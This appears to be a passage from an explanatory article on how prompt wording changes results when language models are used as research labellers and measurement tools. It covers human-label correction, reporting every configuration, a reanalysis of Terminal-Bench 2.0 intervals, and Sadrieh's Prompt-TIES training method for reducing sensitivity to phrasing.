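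The two groups agree that model labels need human labels alongside them. In Ludwig and colleagues' examples from finance and political economy, the choice of model and prompt changed the size, sign and statistical significance of uncorrected estimates. With a valid correction, a poor prompt makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Ludwig and colleagues extend the argument to simulated survey respondents, which can supplement a small sample of real people but not replace it. The method can't be applied directly to a model's own values, because no human label records what a model values. Outside evidence of those values has to come from the model's behaviour, as in Contreras's study.

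### Reporting every result

Baumann and colleagues advise researchers to register their models, prompts and hypotheses in advance, and to report effect sizes and p-values from every configuration. Registration prevents a researcher from trying many configurations and reporting only the convenient ones. For the hostile posts, readers might see ten estimates of the difference between the groups. If nine were close to zero and one was 4.2 points, they would know the finding depended on the wording. Kishore would also report the model versions, the dates of access and the share of replies that the software couldn't read.

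Uncertainty estimates should also account for the choice of configuration. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, which ranks AI agents on computer tasks. The published confidence intervals reflected only variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software that gives the agents their instructions and tools, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

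### Training models to ignore the wording

Another approach is to make the model itself less sensitive to wording. Sadrieh trained models on several phrasings of each example. Training involves calculating how to change each of the model's parameters to improve its answer. In Llama-3.2-1B, different phrasings called for opposite changes to 57% of the parameters, and averaging the changes reduced their size by about a fifth.

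Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest changes for each phrasing, then, for each parameter, averages only the changes in the direction with the larger total. If the changes to one parameter for three phrasings are +0.6, +0.3 and −0.5, the ordinary average is +0.13, while Prompt-TIES gives +0.45.

Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others. For the two small models, Prompt-TIES and a close variant roughly halved how much a question's score varied between phrasings, compared with other training methods. This lowered the Llama model's accuracy somewhat but not the Qwen model's. The advantage disappeared for the two 8B models, perhaps because Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Mixing the phrasings at random gave the best accuracy for three of the four models but did not reliably reduce the variation. Across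 all the methods, the gap between the best and worst phrasing remained between 34% and 57% of the average score, depending on the model.

Training on several phrasings took six to ten hours per model, on one high-end processor for the small models and four for the larger ones. Prompt-TIES also needs more memory for each additional phrasing. Consistent answers can still be wrong. Sadrieh looked at six questions for which an ordinarily trained model's answer changed with the phrasing. The model trained with Prompt-TIES answered four of them the same way under every phrasing, but one of those answers was wrong. Retraining may suit researchers who need a labelling tool, but not those who want to study an existing model, because it produces a different one.

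### Objections to using many prompts

Averaging over prompts can combine answers to different questions, because paraphrasing can change a prompt's meaning, as it did for some of Blumer and colleagues' prompts. If a model labels 20% of posts hostile under half the prompts and 80% under the other half, the average of 50% describes neither half. Such a split is a reason to reread the prompts and the definition of "hostile". But a researcher who removes prompts after seeing the results could also remove those that gave unwelcome answers, so the report should explain any exclusions and include the excluded results.

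The prompts also depend on what their writer thought of. The formulas treat them as random draws from all acceptable prompts, but nobody has a list of those. Ten prompts by one author may be too similar to show most of the variation. Barrie and colleagues used a program to write the paraphrases, partly so that researchers couldn't choose versions that made their results look better, but a program also tends toward certain wordings and sometimes garbles the instruction.

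Testing only a handful of prompts also gives a very rough estimate of how much prompts matter. In Kishore's simulation, the 95% confidence interval for the variance between four prompts ran from 0.016 to 0.996. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three styles of prompting as a sample of common strategies and argues that the prompt contributes little variance compared with other sources. Its result is reasonable evidence about those three styles, but only weakly supports the same conclusion for others.

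A single prompt is enough for some purposes. A company that wants to know how its product behaves should test the exact prompt the product uses. A researcher who compares two groups of texts under one prompt can ignore the prompt's general strictness, which cancels out, but must check whether the prompt treats the groups differently. The researcher can check this, and correct the estimate, with a random sample of human labels. If a pilot with varied prompts shows that wording hardly matters, as in Messing's safety ratings, the money is better spent on more judges or more texts.
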